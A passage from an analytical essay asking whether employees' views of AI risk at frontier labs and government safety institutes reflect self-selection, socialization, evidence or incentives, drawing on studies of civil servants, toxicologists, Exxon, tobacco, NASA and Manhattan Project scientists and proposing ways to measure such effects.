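Agencies complied within weeks. MeriTalk's *CPSC Names Beth Puchek Chief AI Officer* quotes the Consumer Product Safety Commission's new chief AI officer on "impactful, trustworthy SI". The Marine Corps told its personnel in October to use the new term in official writing. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office but said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

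A better measure than word counts would be something the order doesn't dictate, such as the share of an institute's published tests that deal with loss of control. The order dictated the vocabulary of federal documents, so counting words in those from that autumn would show one of the fastest changes of vocabulary on record.

### Officials under a president they didn't vote for

Research on the wider civil service gives a better idea of what happens to officials' own views when the government changes. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched the personnel records of almost two million American federal employees with voter registration data from 1997 to 2019, a period with three changes of president.

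A new president can replace political appointees at will, and their party affiliation shifted with the president's. Appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, and 46 points more likely to be Republicans under a Republican president than under a Democratic one. In the career civil service, the share of Democrats stayed nearly constant, and officials who belonged to the president's party were no more likely to be promoted than others.

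Appointees held only about 0.24% of federal positions, so even a 49-point swing among them changes the Democratic share of the whole workforce by only about 0.12 points (0.0024 × 49). A new president can therefore change the government's stated positions within a day while almost all of its employees stay in place. The share of Democrats among officials did not rise and fall with each transition, as it would have if serving a president tended to convert officials to his party.

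Serving a president they disagreed with seemed to affect how well officials worked. Spenkuch and colleagues studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who oversee government contracts. A Democrat who held the job from 2005 to 2012 served first under a president of the other party and then under one of her own, so the researchers could compare her contracts from the two periods. Differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans therefore can't explain the effect.

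When the president belonged to the other party, an officer's contracts ran over budget by an extra 1% of their original value. This was an increase of about 6% over the average overrun, which implies an average of about 17%. On a $10 million contract, a party mismatch would add about $100,000 to an overrun of roughly $1.7 million. Spenkuch and colleagues put the increase at 8% in an earlier version of the paper, so its size depends somewhat on the method.

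The effect was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort matters most. Officers did not get harder contracts or more work when the other party was in power, so the most likely explanation is morale. In a large survey, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House.

The results of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. A tester who tries ten ways of getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent may miss an eleventh that works. If she joined an institute to prevent catastrophes and now works for one meant to promote innovation, she might stop at ten. Her report would be honest and her estimate of the risk unchanged, but the government would get a more reassuring result than it should.

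Party affiliation isn't the same as a view about AI, however, and officers who manage contracts may respond to politics differently from scientists. The data also end before the upheavals of 2025. AI testers can often earn far more at a lab, so those who lose faith in their institute may leave rather than stay and work less hard. Other research that Spenkuch and colleagues cite found that departures among the most senior civil servants rose in the first year of a new administration, especially in agencies whose staff tended to disagree with the president. If AI testers behave the same way, redirecting an institute would change its average view through attrition.

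### Staff from labs and nonprofits

Another reason to doubt that the institutes are neutral is that their experts learned about AI risk elsewhere. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them have worked at a lab or a nonprofit. For example, Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from the labs, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led governance work at OpenAI. Officials who arrive this way, whether permanently or on loan, may bring their old employer's views and may still be bound by a non-disparagement clause.

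In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the American AI safety institute. Christiano had founded a nonprofit after leaving OpenAI. The staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about an AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's objectivity. According to one source, he had been rushed through the hiring process without their knowledge.

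The report relies on at least two anonymous sources, who may not have worked at NIST, and it doesn't give the number of people who threatened to leave. The Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment the following month, and no mass resignation followed. The report is therefore fair evidence that some people at NIST were unhappy, but poor evidence of a revolt.

If the report is right, existing staff tried to keep Christiano out because they thought he held the wrong beliefs. Theories of self-selection would predict this, but political leaders overruled the staff. The staff had something like an institutional view of their own, since NIST's scientists specialize in measuring things that already exist. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood their apprehension about testing for "hypothetical risks". But he also called Christiano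 "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that President Biden had ordered.

VentureBeat reported that members of Congress from both parties criticized NIST in December 2023 for planning to work with RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. They also complained that the agency had not announced a competitive process for the research grants.

But a person's background is a crude guide to their beliefs. One could not have predicted from Christiano's link to effective altruism that he would disagree with MIRI or later join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Irving puts the chance of extinction at about half, which would be surprising if his old employers had sent him to reassure the government. The White House also seems to have inferred beliefs from background, but in the opposite political direction, when it removed Burns for having worked at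 Anthropic.

An institute that hires from rival labs, nonprofits and universities might have a wider range of views among its staff than any of those organizations. But hiring this way would not add disagreement about beliefs they all share, such as the belief that the most important risks are catastrophic. Excluding everyone who has worked at a lab would remove some of those beliefs, but it would also exclude most of the people able to do the tests.

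The civil service rules are only a partial safeguard. They forbid officials to distort a result, but officials must still use a good deal of judgement in deciding what to test and what counts as a failure. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. Earlier tests of an agent that books flights would check only whether it had booked the right one, but a tester who read every step the agent took might find a serious mistake along the way. Two honest officials could therefore reach different verdicts on the same agent, depending on how much danger each had expected to find.

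## Scientists employed in hazardous industries

Toxicologists faced this difficulty long before AI testers did. Two honest toxicologists can read the same rat study and disagree about whether a chemical endangers people, and since the 1980s researchers have asked whether such judgments depend on who employs the toxicologist. In fields older than AI, researchers have asked scientists in companies, government and universities the same survey questions. For oil, tobacco and the space shuttle, researchers can also compare what employees told one another with what their organizations told the public.

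### Cancer at work

In the late 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a standard for identifying and regulating substances that cause cancer. Lynn suspected from the responses to the proposal that scientists' technical assumptions varied with where they worked. To test this, she interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace hazards) from industry, government and universities (Lynn, 1986, *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*).

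One of her questions was whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 10% of rats at a dose of 1,000 units, and a million workers each receive 1 unit. If risk is proportional to dose, each worker's risk is 1 in 10,000 and about 100 of them will get cancer. If there is a threshold at 5 units, none will. A laboratory would need tens of thousands of rats to expect even a few extra tumours at the workers' dose. A National Academy of Sciences committee had found no conclusive biological evidence for either a threshold or a proportional risk.

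Most industry scientists (80%) and most academics believed in thresholds, compared with 37% of government scientists. But only 27% of industry scientists agreed that a substance shown conclusively to cause tumours in animals should count as a human carcinogen, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government.

Differences in discipline can't explain much of the gap, since Lynn sampled the same two professions in each setting. The gap also remained after she adjusted for age, sex, region, religion and family background. Politics is harder to rule out, because Lynn treated it as part of the pattern and did not adjust for it. Of the industry scientists, 74% had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980, and Reagan's voters were more likely to believe in thresholds.

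Her figures do allow a rough check. Among the 75 people whose vote and view of thresholds she reports, 31 of 39 Reagan voters (79%) believed in thresholds, as did 18 of 36 Carter voters (50%). If voting were the only influence, the share of believers in industry would be

0.74 × 79% + 0.26 × 50% ≈ 72%

Even if no government scientist had voted for Reagan, half of them would still have believed in thresholds, so differences in voting could explain a gap of at most about 22 points. On these figures, politics accounts for at most about half of the actual 43-point gap, though a vote is a crude measure of outlook and the sample is small. Most people probably form their politics before choosing an employer, so that share would be self-selection.

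Lynn found that 89% of industry scientists supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, and very few wanted environmental rules weakened, so they did not simply favour whatever was cheapest for their employers. Still, 67% wanted the rules that protect workers from risks like cancer to stay as they were, while 80% of government scientists wanted them stricter. Each group's majority view suits its employer, because stricter rules cost companies money and give regulators more to do.

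The way Lynn selected her physicians may have widened the gaps between the groups. She drew the industry group from a professional association's membership list. For the other two groups, she used names suggested by heads of agencies and university departments, who may have favored people who shared their views.

### The same rats, read differently

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic), a short version of a 1992 paper, reported an "affiliation bias" in a survey of 170 American toxicologists. Those in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in government and universities did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues then repeated the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and 312 in Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

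The table shows the percentage who agreed with two of the statements, one general and one specific. The general statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The specific one was that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in people.

| Country | Statement | Industry | Government | Universities |
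|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Specific | 22 | 53 | 49 |
| Canada | General | 68 | 68 | 72 |
| Canada | Specific | 42 | 56 | 58 |
| Britain | General | 52 | 50 | 37 |
| Britain | Specific | 30 | 35 | 39 |

In Canada, industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests about as much as other toxicologists did. When a test found cancer, trust fell by 26 points in industry, 12 in government and 13 in universities. In Britain, it fell by 22 points in industry and 15 in government, and rose slightly in universities. American industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests generally, but less confident in a positive result.

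This roughly fits motivated reasoning, in which people accept a method and then find fault with it when the result is unwelcome. But the industry toxicologists may have had good reasons. Laboratories often give animals very large doses, and about 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that effects seen only at high doses make such studies overestimate the danger to humans. Someone who tests products for a living may have seen more false alarms than a professor, in which case the industry toxicologists' views reflect the evidence they share.

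Everyone in these surveys was a toxicologist, so discipline doesn't explain the gap. The type of work might, because academics did more research and industry staff did more testing. Slovic and colleagues also found that women, who generally rated risks higher, made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of the industry group. Even if women were, hypothetically, 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept a positive result, the difference in the share of women would explain only 3 of the 10 points between industry and universities. The surveys also asked about general outlook, such as attitudes to equality and authority, but the researchers did not adjust for the answers when comparing employers.

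The differences are also uncertain. The Canadian groups had 37 to 60 people each, so the standard error of the 16-point gap between industry and universities is about 10 points. The evidence for a real difference is that it appears in the same direction in all three countries and in Lynn's interviews.

### Government on both sides of a dispute

For *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organizations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. This difference between levels of government suggests that government scientists are not simply more cautious than others.

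At the time, the federal government was planning a national waste repository under Yucca Mountain, and the state of Nevada was fighting the plan. Federal scientists sided with industry on a project their employer wanted to build, whereas the government scientists in Lynn's study worked in a field that government was supposed to regulate. An employer's strategy seems to predict these views better than whether it is a for-profit company.

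The effect of employer was independent of research field. Field also mattered, with life scientists seeing more danger than physicists, chemists and engineers. Politics could still explain part of the employer effect, though. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that worry about new technologies among some elite groups was partly a substitute for broader criticism of American society. A scientist with such criticisms might both avoid working for a nuclear company and distrust its waste plans. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* makes the related point that values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise.

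Neither of the two climate change surveys often cited as evidence about employers isolates the effect of employers on scientists' views. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, received replies from 3,146 earth scientists. Of the 77 climate specialists who published mainly on that subject, 75 said that human activity was significantly changing global temperatures. Only 47% of the 103 economic geologists, who study deposits of ores and fuels, said the same. But the survey went mainly to people at universities and government research bodies, so few of these geologists can have worked for mining companies. The gap is between disciplines, so controlling for discipline would remove it. It may come from economic geology's ties to industry, or from geologists knowing less about the modern climate or being used to thinking about natural changes over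 millions of years. Doran and Zimmerman did not adjust for respondents' politics.

In *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), Lefsrud and Meyer analysed survey answers from 1,077 engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, a province that depends heavily on oil. The largest group, 36%, considered climate change a serious problem that people had caused. Sceptics were more often older men in senior positions in the oil and gas industry. These traits overlap so much that the survey can't show how much the employer contributes to scepticism, and political outlook could influence some of them.

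### What Exxon's scientists wrote

Unlike surveys, company archives can show what people told one another. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, compared the company's scientific papers and internal documents with its advertisements in *The New York Times*. About 80% of both the papers and the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but only 12% of the advertisements did, and 81% expressed doubt.

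Geoffrey Supran, Naomi Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf checked the forecasts of ExxonMobil scientists against later warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) reports that between 63% and 83% of the projections, made from 1977 to 2003, were accurate.

ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. It has described its critics as activists and objected that Mobil, a separate company until 1999, placed many of the advertisements. In response to the 2023 study, it cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge found in its favour and praised its employees' conduct. That case concerned what the company had told investors about the future costs of climate regulation, so the ruling didn't settle whether the advertisements were misleading.

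These scientists apparently believed much the same as climate scientists elsewhere, which is evidence against strong self-selection or socialization among them. They could also publish some of what they knew in journals. The company's public position differed from theirs largely because other people wrote the advertisements. Anyone who inferred the scientists' beliefs from the advertisements would have been badly wrong, and readers of an AI lab's press releases could make the same mistake.

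### Tobacco documents and tobacco money

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories, including the companies' own, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Four years later Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, told his employer that the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming and that there was little evidence on the other side. For decades the companies told the public that the question was still open.

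Employers' rules on what scientists could say best explain the scientists' silence. Victor DeNoble, who worked at Philip Morris, found in the early 1980s that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper on the subject and closed his laboratory in 1984. He described the work publicly only in 1994, after the company released him from a confidentiality agreement so that he could testify to Congress.

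The tobacco industry also paid outside scientists. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

This large gap doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. If about 13% of independent reviewers already doubted the harm, the industry could have found 29 sincere doubters among roughly 220 people. Selecting scientists this way produces a misleading literature even if every paper is honest. Funding may also have influenced what the scientists concluded, and the comparison can't distinguish that influence from selection.

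### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 250 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24.

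Shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. If *p* is the chance of losing one on any flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴

This comes to 39% for the engineers' figure and about one in a million for the managers'.

These people all worked on the same programme, so employer alone can't explain a thousandfold difference. Feynman suggested two reasons. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep the government paying for it, which would mean they adjusted their figure for an audience. Or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they and the engineers hardly communicated, in which case the two groups didn't share the same evidence. NASA had put a schoolteacher on *Challenger*, which suggests the managers' confidence was at least partly sincere.

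The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. During a private discussion, a senior executive told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice, although it had received no new data. The vice-president may have been persuaded by his new role, like participants in the experiments that assign people a side, or he may just have given in to pressure.

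### Dissent in Chicago, 1945

The scientists who built the atomic bomb disagreed about using it while still employed to make it. In June 1945, a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely, and proposed first demonstrating the weapon to other countries in an uninhabited place.

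The following month the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists.

| Preferred use of the bomb | Share |
|---|---|
| Whatever was militarily most effective | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 46% |
| A demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers | 26% |
| A public demonstration but no military use | 11% |
| No use, and as much secrecy as possible | 2% |

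The second option was ambiguous. If a "military demonstration" meant an attack on a Japanese target, 61% supported military use, but only 15% clearly did if it meant a harmless show of force. Either way, the scientists working on the bomb disagreed about what to do with it, although wartime secrecy kept the public from learning of the dispute until later.

The Chicago scientists had finished most of their part of the project, so they had time to think and risked little by speaking out. At Los Alamos, where the work was still urgent, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, discouraged people from circulating a petition started by the Chicago physicist Leo Szilard. It is therefore hard to know whether scientists at Los Alamos held different views from those in Chicago or just voiced the same views less.

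Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that it wouldn't, yet Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left for that reason. AI researchers who say that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway might also stay if that rival dropped out. But the other Los Alamos scientists may have thought the continuing war with Japan was reason enough to stay.

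### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tobacco executives denied a danger that their scientists acknowledged in private. AI companies' leaders say openly that their products might cause a catastrophe, so a leaked memo in which their researchers acknowledged the danger would reveal little.

The tendency at NASA for higher ranks to worry less may not hold at every AI lab. Samuel Marks said that senior staff at Anthropic were the most concerned. Perhaps the difference is that NASA's managers had to defend a schedule to politicians, while Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried. Now that Anthropic has shareholders and launch dates, it could become more like NASA.

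The chemical and nuclear surveys are a better comparison, because they covered questions that the available evidence couldn't settle. However, toxicologists outside industry could run their own animal tests, while researchers outside AI labs often can't test unreleased models. Unequal access to evidence could therefore explain more of the difference in views between lab staff and other AI researchers than it did among toxicologists.

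For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 people in companies, universities and civil society groups, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. In both fields they found what they call an "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that crowds out interest in how to govern them. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". A microbiologist who had moved into policy work thought most scientists had no opinion on it.

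Researchers who would rather not think about whether to build a technology can end up matching their employer's strategy without being persuaded of anything, because the employer makes that decision for them. If they find the subject distressing, they also have a motive to avoid it. The attitude appeared in biotechnology too, so it probably isn't unique to AI labs, but a sample of 15 people found largely through personal contacts can't show how common it is.

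Interviewees with views on governance tended to say that most of their colleagues were indifferent to it. Some may have been right, but if many scientists privately believe they are exceptions, each will underestimate how many others are worried. These interviewees also tended to discuss dangers in fields next to their own. One had watched rules develop for companies that make DNA to order, and was "amazed" that there were no equivalent rules for designing new proteins. Working under precautions had apparently socialized this scientist to be more cautious, so that their absence elsewhere seemed strange.

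## Ways to tell the explanations apart

The researchers who surveyed toxicologists and nuclear scientists found that views differed by employer, but they couldn't tell why because they surveyed each person only once. Even a much better survey of AI labs would have this problem. It would record what people say, but not how much of that reflects beliefs they held before joining, changes since then, or adjustment for the audience.

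Anonymity mostly stops people from adjusting their answers for an audience, but it doesn't show whether they already agreed with their employer when they joined or drifted toward its views afterward. Researchers could ask people what they believed when they joined. An OpenAI respondent to Bensinger's 2021 survey volunteered similar information, writing that their estimates hadn't moved much in about two years. But people who change their minds slowly may not notice, so such an answer can't rule out drift.

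Comparing new staff with veterans in the same survey is not a reliable way to tell whether working at a lab changes people's views. Suppose half of each year's recruits put the risk at 10% and the other half at 30%, so that recruits average 20%. If everyone in the more worried half leaves within five years, the veterans average 10%. Working at the lab would seem to have lowered people's estimates by 10 points, even though nobody had changed their mind.

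### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what we should see when researchers follow the same people over time.

| | Self-selection | Socialization | Shared evidence | Speech rules | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | Already agrees with the employer | No special agreement | No special agreement | No special agreement | No special agreement |
| First months | No change | Slow drift | Change after particular documents or arguments | Public statements change on the first day | Drift, larger for people with more to lose |
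| Private against public | Same | Same | Same, apart from secrets | Different | Same |
| Around vesting | No change | No change | No change | No change, unless the employer can take shares back | Less need to defend staying once shares vest |
| After a strategy reversal | Existing staff keep their views, and some leave | Views follow over months | Views follow only if there is new evidence | Public statements follow at once, private views don't | Private views follow, sooner for people with more to lose |
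| After leaving | No change | Fades over months | No change | Public statements change once the rule ends | Fades once there is nothing left to defend |

Socialization and shared evidence are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Records of who changed their minds, and when, can help. If people at a lab raise their risk estimates soon after reading an alarming evaluation, while colleagues without access to it don't, the evaluation is the likely cause. Showing the same document to outsiders would be a stronger test, because they haven't been socialized at the lab. Forecast accuracy can also help, but only on questions that will be settled soon.

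If the prospect of losing unvested shares affects what employees believe about their lab, an engineer's confidence in her lab should slip somewhat in the months after a large block of her shares vests. Before then, she would have to give up those shares if she decided the lab was doing harm and left, so she has a reason not to reach that conclusion. That reason weakens once the shares vest, because she can leave and keep them.

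The study has to measure beliefs rather than count resignations. Many people surely leave soon after a vesting date, but someone who lost faith in the lab a year earlier would also wait for her shares, and so would someone who just wanted a different job.

Experimenters have handed out other assets at random. Nobody will do that with shares in a frontier lab, but changes in the lab's valuation can have a similar effect. Suppose two engineers join six months apart, each receiving shares worth $500,000 at the time, and the share price triples between their start dates. When the second engineer joins, the first engineer's grant is worth $1.5 million, a difference unrelated to their views on AI. If people in the first engineer's position are more confident that their lab makes the world safer, money may be the cause. They have also spent six more months among their colleagues, so one would need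 to check whether the same gap in confidence appears between people hired six months apart when the price was flat.

### Following newcomers

The usual way to separate selection from socialization is to measure people when they arrive and again later. Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and compared their values with those of their firms. She found some support for both explanations. Recruits adjusted more quickly if their values already matched the firm's, and those who went through the most vigorous socialization fitted the firm better than others did. Recruits whose values matched most closely also stayed longer, as self-selection through attrition would predict.

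However, the firms didn't choose at random which recruits to socialize vigorously. Recruits who already liked their firm may have gone to more of its events and spent more time with senior colleagues, so part of the apparent effect of socialization may be due to selection.

A study of AI labs could use the same method to measure beliefs about risk instead of values. Researchers could ask recruits and the lab's leaders to rank 30 statements, such as "a careful company should build frontier models even if they are dangerous", by how far they agree with them. The correlation between a recruit's ranking and the leaders' ranking measures how closely their views match. A recruit who scores 0.6 both on her first day and a year later already agreed with the leaders when she joined, while one who goes from 0.2 to 0.6 moved closer to their views after she joined.

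Questionnaires usually measure each person only a few times. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, got a nearly continuous record by analysing 10.2 million internal emails at a mid-sized technology company, tracking 601 employees month by month from 2009 to 2014. A program sorted the words in each email into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing, and the researchers compared the mix in the emails a person sent with the mix in those she received. They chose categories of style so that two people wouldn't seem culturally alike merely because they were discussing the same customer.

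Their measure of the difference between two mixes is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *O* is the share of each category in outgoing mail, *I* is its share in incoming mail and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *O* log₂(*O*/*M*) + ½ Σ *I* log₂(*I*/*M*)

The divergence equals 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose there were only two categories, "we" and "I", and a newcomer's colleagues used them in a ratio of 80 to 20. If she uses them equally often, the divergence is about 0.073. If she shifts to a ratio of 70 to 30, it falls to about 0.010. In this study, cultural fit is the negative logarithm of the divergence, so it rises as her language approaches theirs.

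By the end of their first year, newcomers on average fit in as well as the average employee. People whom the company later dismissed had never adapted much. Those who later resigned had adapted as quickly as anyone, but their language began to diverge from their colleagues' about halfway through their time there. The company tried hard to hire people who would fit in, yet newcomers' initial fit varied greatly, so screening for a shared outlook may be less effective than employers believe.

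A similar decline at an AI lab might reveal doubts long before a researcher resigns. But email shows only behaviour, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that some people put on a façade. They add that keeping it up is tiring, so people often either come to believe what they are saying or leave.

Doyle, Srivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Alignment at Work*, a working paper on the same company, tried to separate people who had absorbed its way of speaking from people who were only adjusting to whoever they were writing to. They studied about 408,000 pairs of messages and replies. For each type of word, they measured how often a person used it when the message she was answering didn't contain it, and how much more often she used it when the message did. Suppose "we" makes up 2% of the words in her replies when her colleague hasn't used it and 3% when he has. In log-odds, the adjustment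 is

ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 0.42

Employees who stayed used "we" unprompted increasingly often during their first six months. Those the company later dismissed used it unprompted less often but became more likely to repeat it back to colleagues. Doyle and colleagues took the first pattern as a sign that people had come to identify with the group, and the second that they were complying with it.

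When and to whom people at a lab repeat an argument can help show whether they believe it. Suppose an engineer often writes that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. If she writes this only in reply to managers who have just said it, that suggests compliance. If she brings it up herself in messages to friends on other teams, she more likely believes it. Her messages still wouldn't show whether she was persuaded by the argument or by the people around her.

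The technology company let researchers analyse all its internal email on servers inside the firm. A frontier lab with valuable secrets is much less likely to agree. Outsiders could instead survey a few hundred students on AI safety fellowships and doctoral programmes, then ask them the same questions every year, wherever they end up working. If future lab staff and future nonprofit staff already differ by 12 points as students and by 20 points two years into their jobs, selection accounts for 12 points and the jobs for 8.

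Such a panel would have to keep following people who leave the field, since they may be the ones whose views changed most. It would also miss any influence the labs had on students before the first questionnaire. And it would take years, during which AI would change a lot.

### People who change employer

Researchers can get an answer sooner from people who have already worked in two places. The best model for this comes from political science. Cantoni and Pons (2022), in *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?*, wanted to know whether people in some American states vote more because of who they are or because of where they live. They used records covering most of the country's adults in six elections from 2008 to 2018, about 1.5 billion observations in all, and concentrated on voters who moved to another state. Their model is roughly

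*turnout* = *person effect* + *state effect* + *election effect*

Someone who moves from a low-turnout state to a high-turnout one should vote as often as before if only personal traits matter, and as often as her new neighbours if only the state matters. Cantoni and Pons found that movers' turnout shifted about 40% of the way towards that of their new neighbours. Their full calculation attributed 37% of the difference between high-turnout and low-turnout states to place and the other 63% to people's own characteristics.

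The same arithmetic works for labs. Suppose staff at one lab put the risk at 40% on average and staff at another put it at 10%, a gap of 30 points. If people who move from the first lab to the second lower their estimates by 9 points on average, and people who move the other way raise theirs by 9, then

employer's effect = 9/30 = 30%

The other 70% is selection, because people carry it with them when they move. (These figures are invented, as are the others below.)

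People who move between labs in opposite directions will rarely change their risk estimates by equal amounts, because everyone's views may also change as AI advances. If people who move to the calmer lab lower their estimates by 4 points and people who move to the more worried one raise theirs by 14, the employer's effect is half the difference between the two changes, or 9 points. Both groups' estimates also rose by 5 points because of a general increase in worry.

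The method separates selection from what happens after hiring, but it doesn't distinguish the other four explanations from one another. "Selection" here also includes any lasting influence from earlier employers. If people's views are still moving toward their employer's when the study ends, the 30% underestimates the employer's eventual effect.

The speed of the change helps separate the other explanations. Cantoni and Pons found that turnout had jumped by the first election after people moved and then stayed roughly level, while party affiliation changed more gradually. They think the jump came mostly from institutions and the political environment, such as whether a state allows registration on election day, because neighbours would take longer to have an effect. The slower change in affiliation looks more like the influence of other people.

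A sudden change in a researcher's public statements on her first day at a lab suggests a rule about what employees can say, since such a rule applies as soon as she signs the contract. Slow drift over a year or two suggests socialization, though motivated reasoning could look similar. New evidence can also cause a sudden change, since a recruit may see an unreleased model in her first week, but then her anonymous answers should change suddenly too.

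The main weakness of the method is that people who switch employers are unusual. Cantoni and Pons compared each person's turnout before and after moving, which allowed for the possibility that keen voters move to different places from other people. But they still had to assume that people who were becoming keener on voting didn't tend to choose high-turnout states. Movers' turnout showed no trend before they moved, which supported this assumption.

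That assumption is much less safe for AI researchers, who often change employers because they have changed their minds. Jan Leike was already at odds with OpenAI's leaders when he left for Anthropic. If someone becomes more worried in the spring and moves to a more worried lab in the summer, anyone who compares only her January and December views will attribute the change to the new lab, even though it happened before she arrived. Detecting this requires several statements from before each move.

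People who have to change jobs are more informative than people who choose to. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, its staff had to find new jobs whether or not their views had changed. The closure removed the decision to leave, although they still chose where to go. OpenAI created a similar opportunity inside one company when it disbanded its AGI Readiness team and spread the staff across other teams. Anyone who had recorded those people's views before the news could have compared those records with their views a year later.

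There may also be too few switchers to detect an effect. If individual changes in estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average change is about 9 points with 10 people and 5 points with 35. With 10 people, a real effect of 9 points could easily go undetected.

### When the leader or the strategy changes

Another way is to study people who stay at an organization while it changes. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2017) found that American employees gave almost three times as much money to political candidates their chief executive supported as to those the chief executive didn't support. The study used federal donation records for a large sample of S&P 1,500 companies between 1999 and 2014, according to the researchers' summary for the business school CEIBS.

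The threefold difference alone would prove little, because the head of a coal company and its miners might both support a candidate who favours coal without either influencing the other. The researchers therefore also looked at what happened when chief executives left, including those who retired or died. The link between the chief executive's donations and the employees' held around these departures too, even though the company remained in the same industry and most of the staff presumably stayed. This suggests that leaders do influence their employees' donations.

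Employees may have donated to please the boss, though. Federal records list donors with their employers, so a donation is public and may not reflect a sincere preference. Fedaseyeu's 2020 version of the paper adds that employees whose donations conflicted with their chief executive's politics were more likely to leave, so there was some sorting as well.

Frontier labs rarely change chief executives, and the best-known attempt, OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, lasted five days. But a lab can reverse its strategy under the same leader. If what most employees say then changed within a month, self-selection would be too slow to explain it. MIRI's turn to campaigning and the redirection of the government institutes were also reversals, but MIRI changed slowly, and officials have to carry out government policy whatever they think of it.

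### Views that people hide

If staff immediately start defending a new strategy, they may have changed their minds or may just be saying what their employer expects. The most direct way to find out is to vary who will see their answers. Researchers could ask a lab's staff whether the company should stop training more capable models, telling a random half that their names will appear beside their answers and letting the other half answer anonymously. If 15% say yes by name and 35% anonymously, about 20% of the staff hold the view but won't say so publicly. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points.

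An anonymous survey works only if staff trust the promise of anonymity. Many won't, with good reason. Someone who gives her team, job level and start date may be identifiable even if she doesn't give her name.

In a list experiment, participants do not reveal their individual answers to the sensitive question, even to the researchers. Half the participants receive a short list of harmless statements, such as "I work from home at least once a week" and "I would rather be on a smaller team", and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a list that also includes "My employer should stop training more capable models now, whatever its rivals do." Because the researchers assign the lists at random, any difference in the average count should come from the added statement.

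Suppose people agree with an average of 1.9 statements on the short list and 2.3 on the long one. The difference of 0.4 implies that 40% of the staff think their employer should stop. If only 15% say so when asked directly, another 25% hold the view but hide it.

The price of this protection is precision. If each person's count has a standard deviation of 1 and each list goes to 200 people, the margin of error is

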